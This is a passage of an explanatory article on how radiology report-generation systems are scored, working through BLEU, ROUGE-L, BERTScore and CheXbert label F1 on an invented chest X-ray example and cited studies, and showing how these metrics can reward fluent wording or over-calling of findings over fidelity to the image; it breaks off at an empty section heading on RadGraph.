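# How radiology report metrics and training rewards favour plausible wording over what the image shows

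## What a generated report is compared with

In radiology report generation, a program takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a CT scan (a stack of X-ray cross-sections that form a three-dimensional picture), and writes a few sentences about what it shows. Normally a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images, writes the report, but radiologists are in short supply. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* that diagnostic imaging among Americans on Medicare grew by 85% between 2003 and 2016, while the number of practising radiologists grew by 13%.

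The findings section of a radiology report lists in detail what the radiologist observed, and the impression summarises and interprets it. Other sections give the reason for the examination (the indication), the technique, and any earlier scans the radiologist consulted. Programs typically write the findings section, though some write the impression instead. Much of the wording is stock phrasing, especially when the chest is healthy. *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a specimen report in which the heart size is normal and the findings end with "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Clear lungs."

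One neural network in the program turns the image into numbers that describe its visual features, and a second network turns those numbers into text, word by word. Developers usually train the program by supervised fine-tuning, in which they show it images with radiologists' reports and adjust it until it predicts each next word of those reports well. They then test it on images kept out of training. The radiologist's report on each test image is the reference report, and the program's output is the candidate report. A second program usually compares the two, since radiologists' time is expensive. Of the 14 report-generation models that Tran and colleagues reviewed, only four had any human evaluation.

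Four public collections of images and reports recur in this research:

- MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations, as Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, describe.
- IU-Xray, or Open-I, from Indiana, is much smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports by the count in *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*.
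- CheXpert Plus, from Stanford, pairs 223,228 chest X-ray images with 187,711 reports, according to Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*.
- CT-RATE, which Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, introduced, contains 25,692 chest CT scans of 21,304 patients, each with a report.

Chest X-rays dominate. They were the subject of 82 of the 100 papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, against five on chest CT.

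### Fluency, reference agreement and image fidelity

A candidate report has three properties that are easily confused: fluency (how well it reads), reference agreement (how closely its content matches the reference report), and image fidelity (how accurately it describes the image). Patients need image fidelity, but most metrics measure reference agreement, and casual readers mostly notice fluency.

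A reader study of 478 emergency patients shows how far fluency and fidelity can come apart. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, gave three chest radiologists each patient's X-ray with six reports, five from AI models and one from the radiologist who had originally read the scan. The readers did not know which was which, and they rated clarity and accuracy separately. Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, got good or excellent marks for clarity in 88.0% of ratings, better than the 78.1% for the human reports. Yet 43.0% of the ratings of Lingshu found an unacceptable miss that mattered clinically, against 13.9% for the human reports. Google's MedGemma had the worst clarity of all (69.7%) and far fewer such misses (16.8%). The two properties can also go together: AIRead, a commercial model, beat the human reports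 on clarity and had a miss rate of only 5.3%. (AIRead's developer, Soombit.ai, appears among the authors' affiliations.)

A report's agreement with the reference can also differ from its accuracy about the image, because the reference is one person's reading on one day. Suppose an X-ray shows a small lump in the lung and the radiologist overlooked it. A generated report that also omits the lump matches the reference. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing two texts provides no evidence of a finding that both omit. If a better program does report the lump, its score falls because the reference doesn't support the finding. A metric that used the human reports in the emergency study as references would probably count many of AIRead's advantages over them as mistakes.

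How often reference reports are found to be wrong depends heavily on who checks them and how. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) covered 25,104 X-rays with finished reports. Software flagged 5,289 apparent discrepancies, and after two rounds of human review, 35 clinically relevant misses remained, or 0.1% of all cases. This is closer to a lower bound than an estimate, because people reviewed only the cases the software had flagged. The 13.9% in the emergency study came from specialists who rated every report. Those patients were ill enough to have a CT scan the same day, and radiologists in training had written many of the reports. Reports can also name the wrong side. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* (Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues, 2022) collected 279 patients' chest X-ray reports to which radiologists had later added corrections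 for a wrong side or a missed finding.

The gap between text and image also shows up in CheXpert Plus, which used software to label each report for 14 categories, mostly conditions such as pneumonia. The labels were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a labeller misses conditions or adds wrong ones. The best score was 0.93 against labels from radiologists who had read only the reports, but 0.44 against labels from radiologists who had looked only at the images. The software read the reports well, but the reports were a poor guide to what other radiologists saw. Some of the gap arises because the test counted any condition that a report did not mention as absent, and radiologists do not mention everything. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) had already found a similar mismatch in the older CheXpert collection. There, a program trained to predict the image labels from the report text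 matched them better than radiologists who labelled the reports, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1.

### What a reference contains that no image can show

Reference reports also contain true statements that nobody could derive from the image. The radiologists who wrote the MIMIC-CXR reports had a summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier scans to compare with the new one, while a program often gets a single X-ray.

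*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts this extra material into types: comparisons with earlier scans, mentions of past procedures, notes on who telephoned whom, remarks on the camera view, and recommendations for further tests. A keyword search found mentions of an earlier study in 52.6% of the chest X-ray reports in the MIMIC-CXR training set. A similar search of the brain MRI collection behind *brat* (2025) found them in 94% of reports.

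Even the choice of which absent diseases to mention depends on more than the image. Faced with a normal X-ray, one radiologist may write that there is no acute process in the heart or lungs, and another that there is no sign of pneumonia. Both are right, and the image alone gives no reason to prefer either. The indication influences the choice. When radiologists did not report a pneumothorax (air leaked into the space around the lung), Nguyen and colleagues found that they explicitly denied one in 42.7% of cases if the indication had raised the possibility and in 9.1% if it had not. For pneumonia the figures were 25.0% and 8.9%. A program without the indication has to guess which denials the reference will contain, and wrong guesses lower its score on a metric that compares wording.

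Schwartz and colleagues print a real reference report that contains the phrase "again seen" three times and twice describes a shadow as having developed since the last scan. For the same patient, Microsoft's MAIRA-2 model produced a report that mentioned an earlier PET-CT scan and the removal of a chest tube, neither of which a single X-ray can show.

Models learn this habit from their training text. According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), models trained on such references without the earlier scans produce phrases like "unchanged" even for patients with no earlier scans. In a small clinician review in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), 8 of 22 generated reports contained unsupported comparisons with earlier scans. Lim and colleagues used a wider definition, any information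 that a single frontal X-ray could not supply, and found it in 5.4% to 17.4% of the ratings of the four open-source models. The human reports had almost none, partly because the study excluded patients whose original reports contained comparisons.

One response is to clean the reference reports. *RadVLM* (2025), which presents a model that reads one X-ray at a time, used a language model to remove mentions of earlier studies before training. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues had tried a broader clean-up, which lowered the share of training reports that mentioned an earlier study from 52.6% to 30.5%. When they trained the same language model on the cleaned reports instead of the originals, the share of its outputs with content that the inputs could not support fell from 32.2% to 18.5%. So the wording of the references affects what models make up, though cleaning removed only part of the problem.

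An unsupported comparison differs from an invented finding, which is an abnormality that appears in the candidate but not in the image. "Unchanged small effusion" may describe a real effusion but compare it with an imaginary earlier scan. A metric that only compares texts still counts "unchanged" as a match whenever the reference contains the word, whether or not the program had any basis for it.

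### A running example

We can test each metric on the same short, invented case. Its reference report reads: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal."

A pleural effusion is fluid in the pleural space, the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax is air in that gap, which can make the lung collapse. The cardiac silhouette is the outline of the heart on the X-ray, which doctors use to judge the heart's size. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung. The right lower lobe is the bottom section of the right lung.

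To avoid the complications above, we assume that the reference is accurate and complete for this image. A candidate whose content agrees with the reference is then also faithful to the image, and if a metric ranks the candidates badly, the reference is not the cause.

| Candidate | Text | What is wrong with it | Clinician's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful paraphrase | "There is a little fluid in the left pleural space. The cardiac silhouette is not enlarged. No pneumothorax is seen." | Nothing | Accept |
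| B, normal template | "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." | Denies the effusion | Reject |
| C, wrong side | "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." | Puts the effusion on the wrong side | Reject |
| D, invented finding | "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal. Right lower lobe pneumonia." | Adds a disease that is not there | Reject |

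All four are fluent. Only A is true throughout, and it is also the one that looks least like the reference.

Candidate B contains an omission: it leaves out a finding in the reference or reports it as absent. It is also a normal template, a fixed report of normal findings that a program could print for every patient without using the image. It would be correct for a healthy patient, but here it fails to report fluid that may point to heart failure or an infection.

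Candidate C differs from the reference by one word, but that word causes two errors. The report omits the effusion on the left and adds one on the right. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026) notes that a mistake of this kind can lead to an intervention on the wrong side of the chest. If the effusion grew and had to be drained, the needle could go into the healthy side.

Candidate D includes everything in the reference but wrongly adds a sentence that could lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics for an infection the patient doesn't have. The errors in B, C and D are all clinically significant, meaning a radiologist would judge that they could change the patient's care.

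### What the scores are for

Researchers use a metric's score in three ways. They report it, usually in a table comparing a new model with older ones. They use it to select the highest-scoring version of a model, or the highest-scoring of several candidate reports. They also train with it, through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model with the score of each report it writes and so makes high-scoring text more likely. A flaw in the metric does more damage at each step, from misleading readers of a results table to changing what the model writes. This kind of score can't help after deployment, because the reference it needs is the radiologist's report, which the program is still drafting.

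Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, a software package that gathers the main metrics in one place, divide them into four families:

- Word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that the candidate and the reference share.
- Extracted-finding metrics, such as CheXbert label F1 and RadGraph F1, turn each report into a list of conditions, or a map of observations and body parts, and compare the results.
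- Composite metrics, such as RadCliQ, combine several other scores, with weights that researchers fitted to radiologists' own error counts.
- Language-model judges, such as GREEN, use a large language model to compare the two reports and list the candidate's errors.

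## Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE were developed outside medicine, BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries. Developers of report generators later adopted both. Most of the 14 models that Tran and colleagues reviewed had a BLEU score of some kind. Neither metric uses the image or any medical knowledge.

### BLEU

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "pleural" is a 1-gram and "pleural effusion" is a 2-gram. BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

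$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(C(g),\,R(g)\big)}{\sum_g C(g)}$$

Here g runs over the distinct n-grams in the candidate, C(g) is the number of times g occurs in the candidate, and R(g) is the number of times it occurs in the reference. Taking the smaller of the two counts, called clipping, stops a candidate from earning credit by repetition. For example, a candidate that repeats "no" ten times has a 1-gram precision of 1/10 against the running example's reference, but would have a perfect precision of 1 without clipping.

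BLEU-N then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths 1 to N and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here, c and r are the number of words in the candidate and the reference. Without the penalty, the two-word candidate "No pneumothorax" would get a perfect BLEU-2 score. The penalty lowers it to 0.02.

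Scoring candidate B, the normal template, involves every step of the calculation. In lower case and without punctuation, B reads "no pleural effusion no pneumothorax heart size is normal", which has nine words, one fewer than the reference. All nine occur in the reference, but "no" occurs twice in B and only once in the reference, so clipping leaves 8 matches out of 9. Of B's eight 2-grams, only "no pleural" is missing from the reference, which gives 7 out of 8. The geometric mean of 8/9 and 7/8 is 0.88, the brevity penalty is 0.89, and their product is 0.79.

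| Candidate | 1-gram precision | 2-gram precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 | Clinician's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, wrong side | 9/10 | 7/9 | 1 | 0.84 | Reject |
| B, normal template | 8/9 | 7/8 | 0.89 | 0.79 | Reject |
| D, invented finding | 10/14 | 9/13 | 1 | 0.70 | Reject |
| A, faithful paraphrase | 5/20 | 2/19 | 1 | 0.16 | Accept |

Candidate A, the only true report, scores lowest by a wide margin. On BLEU-4, which radiology papers often report, it scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, which makes one factor in the product zero. C still gets 0.78. Researchers usually reduce this problem by adding up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so that one report without a three-word match does not make the whole score zero. For single reports, they can use a smoothed variant.

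Published BLEU-4 scores on chest X-rays are low. Tran and colleagues report about 0.1 for one model and 0.134 for another. At these scores, most of a model's four-word sequences don't appear in the references, and those that do are probably mostly stock phrases.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of metrics, of which radiology papers most often report ROUGE-L. It depends on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may stand in between. If L is the length of that list, then

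$$P = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

P is precision (the share of the candidate's words that are in the list), and R is recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the list). As before, c and r are the word counts of the candidate and the reference. β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and F simplifies to 2L/(c + r).

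The longest list for candidate A is "left pleural no pneumothorax is", and for B it is "pleural effusion no pneumothorax heart size is normal". C matches the reference in every word except "right", so L is 9 and F is 18/20. D contains the whole reference, so its recall is perfect, and the four extra words about pneumonia only partly reduce its precision.

| Candidate | L | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
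|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, wrong side | 9 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| B, normal template | 8 | 8/9 | 8/10 | 0.84 |
| D, invented finding | 10 | 10/14 | 10/10 | 0.83 |
| A, faithful paraphrase | 5 | 5/20 | 5/10 | 0.33 |

BLEU-2 gave the same order. The gap between B and D is too small to mean much, because D overtakes B when β = 1.2, which favours recall. A ranks last for every β because both its precision and its recall are lower than those of the other three.

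### Why the true report comes last

Both metrics give every word the same weight. For example, three generated reports might each change one word of a reference that contains "small left pleural effusion". "Tiny left pleural effusion" means practically the same thing, "small right pleural effusion" puts the fluid on the wrong side, and "no left pleural effusion" means the fluid is absent. All three reports get the same ROUGE-L score, 0.90. The penalty is even smaller in a longer report, where one wrong word in a hundred lowers the score by 0.01, whether the word is "left" or "seen".

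Sentences that report normal findings also raise overlap scores, since they recur from report to report. "No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." makes up six of the reference's ten words. A candidate with just those two sentences gets a ROUGE-L of 0.75, more than twice the score of the faithful paraphrase, although it leaves out the only abnormality. Its BLEU-2 is 0.51 because of the brevity penalty. Candidate B adds "No pleural effusion", which is false, but its ROUGE-L rises to 0.84 because the reference also contains the words "pleural effusion".

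BLEU and ROUGE also give low scores to paraphrases that are correct. "Fluid" gets no credit when the reference says "effusion", nor does "cardiac silhouette" when it says "heart". In translation, BLEU can compare a text with several reference translations, so different wordings can match. A radiology test set normally has only one report per examination, so a program scores higher by using the usual phrases of the radiologists who wrote the references.

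Tests on real reports give a similar picture. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, took 599 sentences or passages from an existing benchmark, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. A metric passed if it scored the faithful rewrite higher. BLEU-2 passed 51.3% of the time, BLEU-4 48.9% and ROUGE-L 47.3%, about what tossing a coin would achieve. (Ties counted as failures, which pulls the figures down a little.)

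In a second test, Yang and colleagues wrote five versions of each of 2,448 hospital reports, ranging from a harmless rewording to a version with every statement inverted. The second-worst version turned all the abnormal findings into normal ones. The worst also turned the normal findings into abnormal ones, so it missed the patient's real problems and made up others. BLEU-1 still scored the worst version above the second-worst in 65% of cases, and ROUGE-L did so in 56%. Yang and colleagues explain that the inversion puts disease words back into the text, where they match an abnormal reference. They designed the test to support their own metric, and its edits suit the way that metric works. This is a reason to be cautious about their metric's lead, but hardly a reason to doubt results this poor for BLEU and ROUGE.

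*ReEvalMed* (2025) also found that BLEU and ROUGE-L often penalise clinically harmless changes of style or structure. BLEU was somewhat better at detecting real errors, especially omissions. BLEU's brevity penalty may help, since a report that leaves something out is usually shorter.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric of the same name for general text, which addresses the paraphrase problem. The paper's example is the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares two words with the reference.

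BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to each word (or piece of a word) according to its meaning and its neighbours. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings. For every word in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the candidate, and it averages these best similarities to get recall. Precision works the other way round:

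$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j}\; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_{i}\; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j$$

The vectors x and y are the embeddings of words in the reference and the candidate, respectively, scaled to length 1. Their dot product is therefore their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. The final score is an F-score that weights precision and recall equally. "Fluid" can now get most of the credit for "effusion", which raises candidate A's score.

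Candidate C also benefits from partial credit for related words. The language model learned its embeddings by predicting missing words from their surroundings, and "left" and "right" fit the same gaps, so their embeddings are similar. If their similarity is 0.9 and every other word in C matches perfectly, C's BERTScore is 0.99, compared with a ROUGE-L score of 0.90. Partial credit reduces the penalty for paraphrases, but also for errors that replace a word with a related one.

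BERTScore can optionally give more weight to words that appear in fewer of the reference texts. This could make matters worse in radiology, because "no" occurs in nearly every report and would get a weight close to zero, and "left" and "right" are also common.

Two studies have measured how BERTScore responds to rewording and to errors. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used chest CT reports from CT-RATE. When a language model reworded generated reports, with the intention that their content stay the same, BERTScore and the word-overlap metrics fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the program that wrote the reports. When the language model inserted multiple errors into radiologists' reports, mostly by naming the wrong side or reversing a negation, BERTScore fell by about 2%. Nobody independently checked the inserted errors, so some may have been milder than intended.

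Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, edited reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. Paraphrasing lowered BLEU by 14.2% and BERTScore by 6.6%. Reversing negations also lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, and moving a finding to the wrong vertebrae lowered it by 5.3%. Changing headers and length, which did not affect the diagnosis, lowered it by 11.5%. The paper's classification of edits as harmless or harmful was not always convincing. It counted "disc protrusion" as a synonym for "disc bulge", which many radiologists would dispute, and exchanging "stenosis" for "narrowing" as an error, though the two words mean nearly the same. But the results for negation and location do not depend on those choices.

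BERTScore is also hard to interpret because its raw values lie close together. Palau and colleagues gave several models a slice of a spine MRI. MAIRA-2, a model for chest X-rays, began its report by saying that the lungs were well expanded and clear, before describing the spine. Its average BERTScore on the collection containing that slice was still 89.7 out of 100, against 91.6 for the best model. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling that subtracts the typical score of two unrelated sentences and stretches what remains. This makes the scores easier to read without changing how the models rank. Studies also differ in which language model they use to compute BERTScore and whether they rescale, as Xu and colleagues point out, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

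### Right and wrong reports side by side

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) prints several generated answers with their scores and a verdict on whether a radiologist would accept them. Its authors work for Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI and developed the system described in the paper, and they use the examples to argue for their own scoring method. In both pairs below, the acceptable report comes from their system and the unacceptable one from a version of MedGemma.

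| X-ray | Candidate | Acceptable? | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | "Cervical spondylosis." | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.819 |
| Shoulder | "Cannot be determined from this image." | No | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.819 |
| Chest | Reports the lung shadowing and the effusion | Yes | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.855 |
| Chest | Denies any effusion | No | 0.048 | 0.187 | 0.843 |
| Pelvis | Describes the destructive bone lesion | Yes | 0.102 | 0.345 | 0.899 |
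| Pelvis | "Pelvic asymmetry" | No | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.812 |

Cervical spondylosis is wear of the spine in the neck. The reference described this condition at length, as narrowed discs, worn joints and a slipped vertebra, but never used the words "cervical" or "spondylosis". The two-word diagnosis therefore scores zero on both overlap metrics, like the refusal to answer in the shoulder case. BERTScore does not distinguish the diagnosis from the refusal either.

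Within each pair, the acceptable report scores higher on all three metrics, but the BERTScore gap is only 0.01 for the chest and 0.09 for the pelvis. Scores are also not comparable between patients. The unacceptable chest report has a higher BERTScore (0.843) than the correct diagnosis of the neck (0.819). A model's average score mixes such cases, so it partly reflects how long and how conventional the reports are.

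A company picked these few examples to make a point, so they cannot show how often such cases occur. The verdicts are also less strict than the table suggests. The accepted chest report describes effusions on both sides, but the reference mentions one only on the right.

### The case for word overlap

Researchers know most of this and still report BLEU and ROUGE, partly for good reasons. The metrics take very little computation, even on hundreds of thousands of reports. They work for any part of the body and need neither labelled data nor a second neural network, which could make its own mistakes. Anyone who prepares the text the same way gets the same score, and, as Yang and colleagues also point out, that score can be compared with those in older papers.

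BLEU and ROUGE are also sensitive to small differences between reports. Almost any change of wording changes their scores, while a metric that reduces each report to a short list of diseases gives many different texts the same score. This sensitivity helps developers choose between similar versions of a model, and it is one reason some researchers have used BLEU-4 as a training reward, although the scores mostly reflect wording.

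Overlap scores are therefore most informative when style hardly varies. In Yang and colleagues' five-version test, every version had been reworded in a similar way, so the versions differed mainly in how many findings were wrong. BLEU-2 ordered 77.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 66.0% for GREEN, a language-model judge that requires far more computation. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing BLEU with radiologists' error counts. BLEU correlated weakly with the counts among candidate reports for the same patient, and not detectably across patients.

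## Extracted findings: CheXbert labels and RadGraph entities

Overlap metrics rank candidate A last because it rewords the reference's facts. A metric can avoid that mistake by extracting the facts from each report and comparing those. In chest X-ray research, most of this extraction is done by two programs, CheXbert, which reduces a report to 14 labels, and RadGraph, which turns it into a network of medical terms. Both work only on text, so the resulting scores still measure how well a report agrees with the reference, not how accurately it describes the image.

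### How CheXbert labels a report

*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) builds its classifier from BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Fourteen small output layers each convert those numbers into an answer for one label.

Twelve of the labels are abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the heart and the tissue around it), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), lung opacity, lung lesion, edema (fluid in the lung tissue), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), pneumonia, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural disease and fracture. A thirteenth label covers support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. For each of these 13, the classifier assigns "positive" if the report describes the finding as present, "negative" if it describes the finding as absent, "uncertain" if it expresses uncertainty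 about the finding, and "blank" if it does not mention the finding. The last label, No Finding, can only be positive or blank.

CheXbert first learned from about 190,000 Stanford reports to imitate an older program, which searched for listed phrases and applied hand-written rules. It then learned from 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, which taught it wordings that the rules got wrong. For example, the older program did not recognise "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly, and it marked a heart as enlarged when the report called it slightly larger but still within the normal range. CheXbert labelled both correctly.

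On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert's labels reached an average F1 of 0.798 against a radiologist's labels. The older program reached 0.743 and a second radiologist 0.805. CheXbert's F1 varied widely by label. It was 0.94 for atelectasis and 0.92 for pleural effusion, but 0.64 for No Finding and 0.53 for other pleural disease. A score that depends on the weaker labels therefore reflects many of the classifier's own errors.

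### From labels to a score

To score a candidate, researchers run CheXbert on the candidate and on the reference, and reduce each answer to yes or no. "Positive" counts as yes, and "negative" and "blank" count as no. Researchers differ on "uncertain", which some count as yes and others as no. For each label, a true positive (TP) is a yes in both reports, a false positive (FP) is a yes only in the candidate, and a false negative (FN) is a yes only in the reference. Then

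$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The formula ignores labels that are "no" for both reports, so shared denials such as "no pneumothorax" add nothing to the score. This is an improvement on word overlap, which rewards them. A template report of a normal X-ray can score only through the No Finding label.

Papers report four forms of the score. Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all labels and computes one F1, so common conditions affect the score most. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each label and averages them, so fracture counts as much as pleural effusion. Either can use all 14 labels or only five: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) used the five so that its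 results could be compared with earlier work.

CheXbert F1 varies widely with the averaging method and the number of labels. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives four scores for the same reports, generated by its model ARIVE on MIMIC-CXR. With five labels, the reports score 0.652 (micro) and 0.555 (macro). With 14 labels, they score 0.603 (micro) and 0.437 (macro). A paper that gives a "CheXbert F1" without stating the averaging method and label set leaves out information that readers need.

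### What 14 labels leave out

The reference in the running example has one positive label, pleural effusion. If the classifier labels every sentence correctly, the four candidates score as follows. (Published scores combine counts over a whole test set, but the principle is the same.)

| Candidate | Positive labels | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Clinician's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful paraphrase | Pleural effusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Accept |
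| C, wrong side | Pleural effusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Reject |
| D, invented finding | Pleural effusion, pneumonia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | Reject |
| B, normal template | No Finding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | Reject |

The paraphrase now ranks first instead of last, and the normal template scores 0. "Tiny left pleural effusion" now scores 1 and "no left pleural effusion" scores 0, although both had the same ROUGE-L score.

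But candidate C gets full credit even though it puts the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, because the labels do not record side, place or size. A trace of fluid has the same label as an effusion that fills half the chest, and a breathing tube in the right position has the same label as one that has slipped into a single lung. Findings outside the list are not recorded at all. Air under the diaphragm, for example, has no label, though it can be a sign of a perforated bowel and may call for emergency surgery. A candidate that omits it loses no credit unless CheXbert gives that candidate a positive No Finding. Smit and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test rarer conditions. A newer classifier, SRR-BERT, has 55 labels, which reduces the number of unrecorded findings but does not remove the problem.

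CheXbert gives one answer per condition, so its labels also cannot show that a report contradicts itself. Delbrouck and colleagues include a generated report that describes a small right effusion in one sentence and no effusion in the next. A doctor would notice the contradiction, but CheXbert's positive labels for the report simply include an enlarged heart and leave out effusion.

### Why F1 rewards over-calling

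F1 also has a mathematical property that matters for invented findings. Suppose that a finding is present in a fraction p of the reference reports. A program without any information about the image asserts it in a fraction q of its candidates, picked at random. Out of n reports, the program is right about npq, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{npq}{nq} = p, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{npq}{np} = q, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

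(These are expected values, which a large test set will come close to.) The derivative of F1 with respect to q is

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial q} = \frac{2p^2}{(p+q)^2}$$

This is always positive, so every additional guess raises the expected score. The program therefore scores highest when it reports the finding for every patient, which gives F1 = 2p/(1+p).

If a finding has a prevalence of 30%, a program that never asserts it gets an F1 score of 0. Asserting the finding at random in 10% of reports scores 0.15, and doing so in 30% of reports, the true rate, scores 0.30. Asserting it in every report scores 0.46, although 70% of those claims are wrong. Plain accuracy would reverse this ranking, giving 70% to the program that never asserts the finding and 30% to the one that always does.

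Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this result for uninformative classifiers in general, and a broader one for classifiers that have some information. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, a finding it rates at 30% is present in 30% of such cases. To maximise F1, such a model should assert a finding whenever its probability is at least half the best F1 the model can achieve. F1 cannot exceed 1, so this threshold is never above 50%, and it is often much lower. If the best achievable F1 for a finding is 0.5, the model should assert it at any probability of 25% or more, and about three in four claims near that threshold will be false.

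The incentive to over-call depends on how well the model can detect the finding. If the model detects it almost perfectly, the threshold is close to one half and few cases are doubtful. The threshold is lowest for findings the model detects badly, where a guess is also most likely to mislead a doctor. A careful radiologist would hedge in such cases or leave the finding out. However, the theorem describes which behaviour gets the highest score, and supervised fine-tuning alone does not train a model directly towards it.

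### Common and rare findings

Averaging changes which guesses pay off. Smit and colleagues list how often each label was positive in the 190,460 Stanford reports. Support devices appeared in 56.5%, lung opacity in 49.4%, pleural effusion in 40.4% and edema in 26.1%, while pneumonia was positive in only 2.4%. From these frequencies we can work out what an image-blind program would score if it wrote the same report for every patient:

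| What every candidate asserts | Micro F1, 14 labels | Macro F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Support devices, lung opacity and pleural effusion | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| All 13 labels except No Finding | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The fixed report with the highest micro F1 asserts only the three most common labels. As the theorem predicts, it leaves out edema, whose frequency of 0.26 is just below half the report's micro F1 of 0.54. If the program added pneumonia to every report, it would be right about 24 patients in every 1,000 and wrong about the other 976. Because micro F1 pools errors across labels, the score would fall from 0.54 to 0.46.

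Macro F1 would rise slightly, because the pneumonia score goes from 0 to 0.05 despite the 976 errors and the scores for the other 13 labels do not change. Macro-averaging therefore does not penalise false claims of a finding that a program cannot detect at all. Lipton and colleagues likewise conclude that when a classifier is uninformative about a rare label, the best strategy is never to predict the label under micro F1 and always to predict it under macro F1.

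They also found this behaviour in their own program, which labelled biomedical articles with subject terms from a list of 26,853. When they set its thresholds to maximise macro F1, it assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The thresholds that maximised micro F1 produced nothing odd. A good average score can hide this behaviour because the program predicts many other labels sensibly.

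Macro-averaging is useful because micro F1 hardly reflects skill at rare findings. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with two labels, one present in half of cases and the other in a tenth. Blind guessing gives a macro F1 of 0.42. Predicting the rare label perfectly doubles that, while predicting the common one perfectly raises it only to 0.59. A developer who wants a program to detect fractures has reason to prefer macro F1, but should also report precision and recall for each label so readers can see whether the score comes from detection or from guessing.

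The 0.54 in the table is also a useful baseline. The seven models that Huang and colleagues compared on MIMIC-CXR had micro F1 scores between 0.520 and 0.603 on 14 labels. These scores cannot be compared directly with the 0.54, because findings occur at different rates in the two hospitals' reports. Still, a micro F1 around 0.5 is weak evidence that a model has used the image, unless the paper also gives a fixed report's score on the same test set.

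### How RadGraph represents a report

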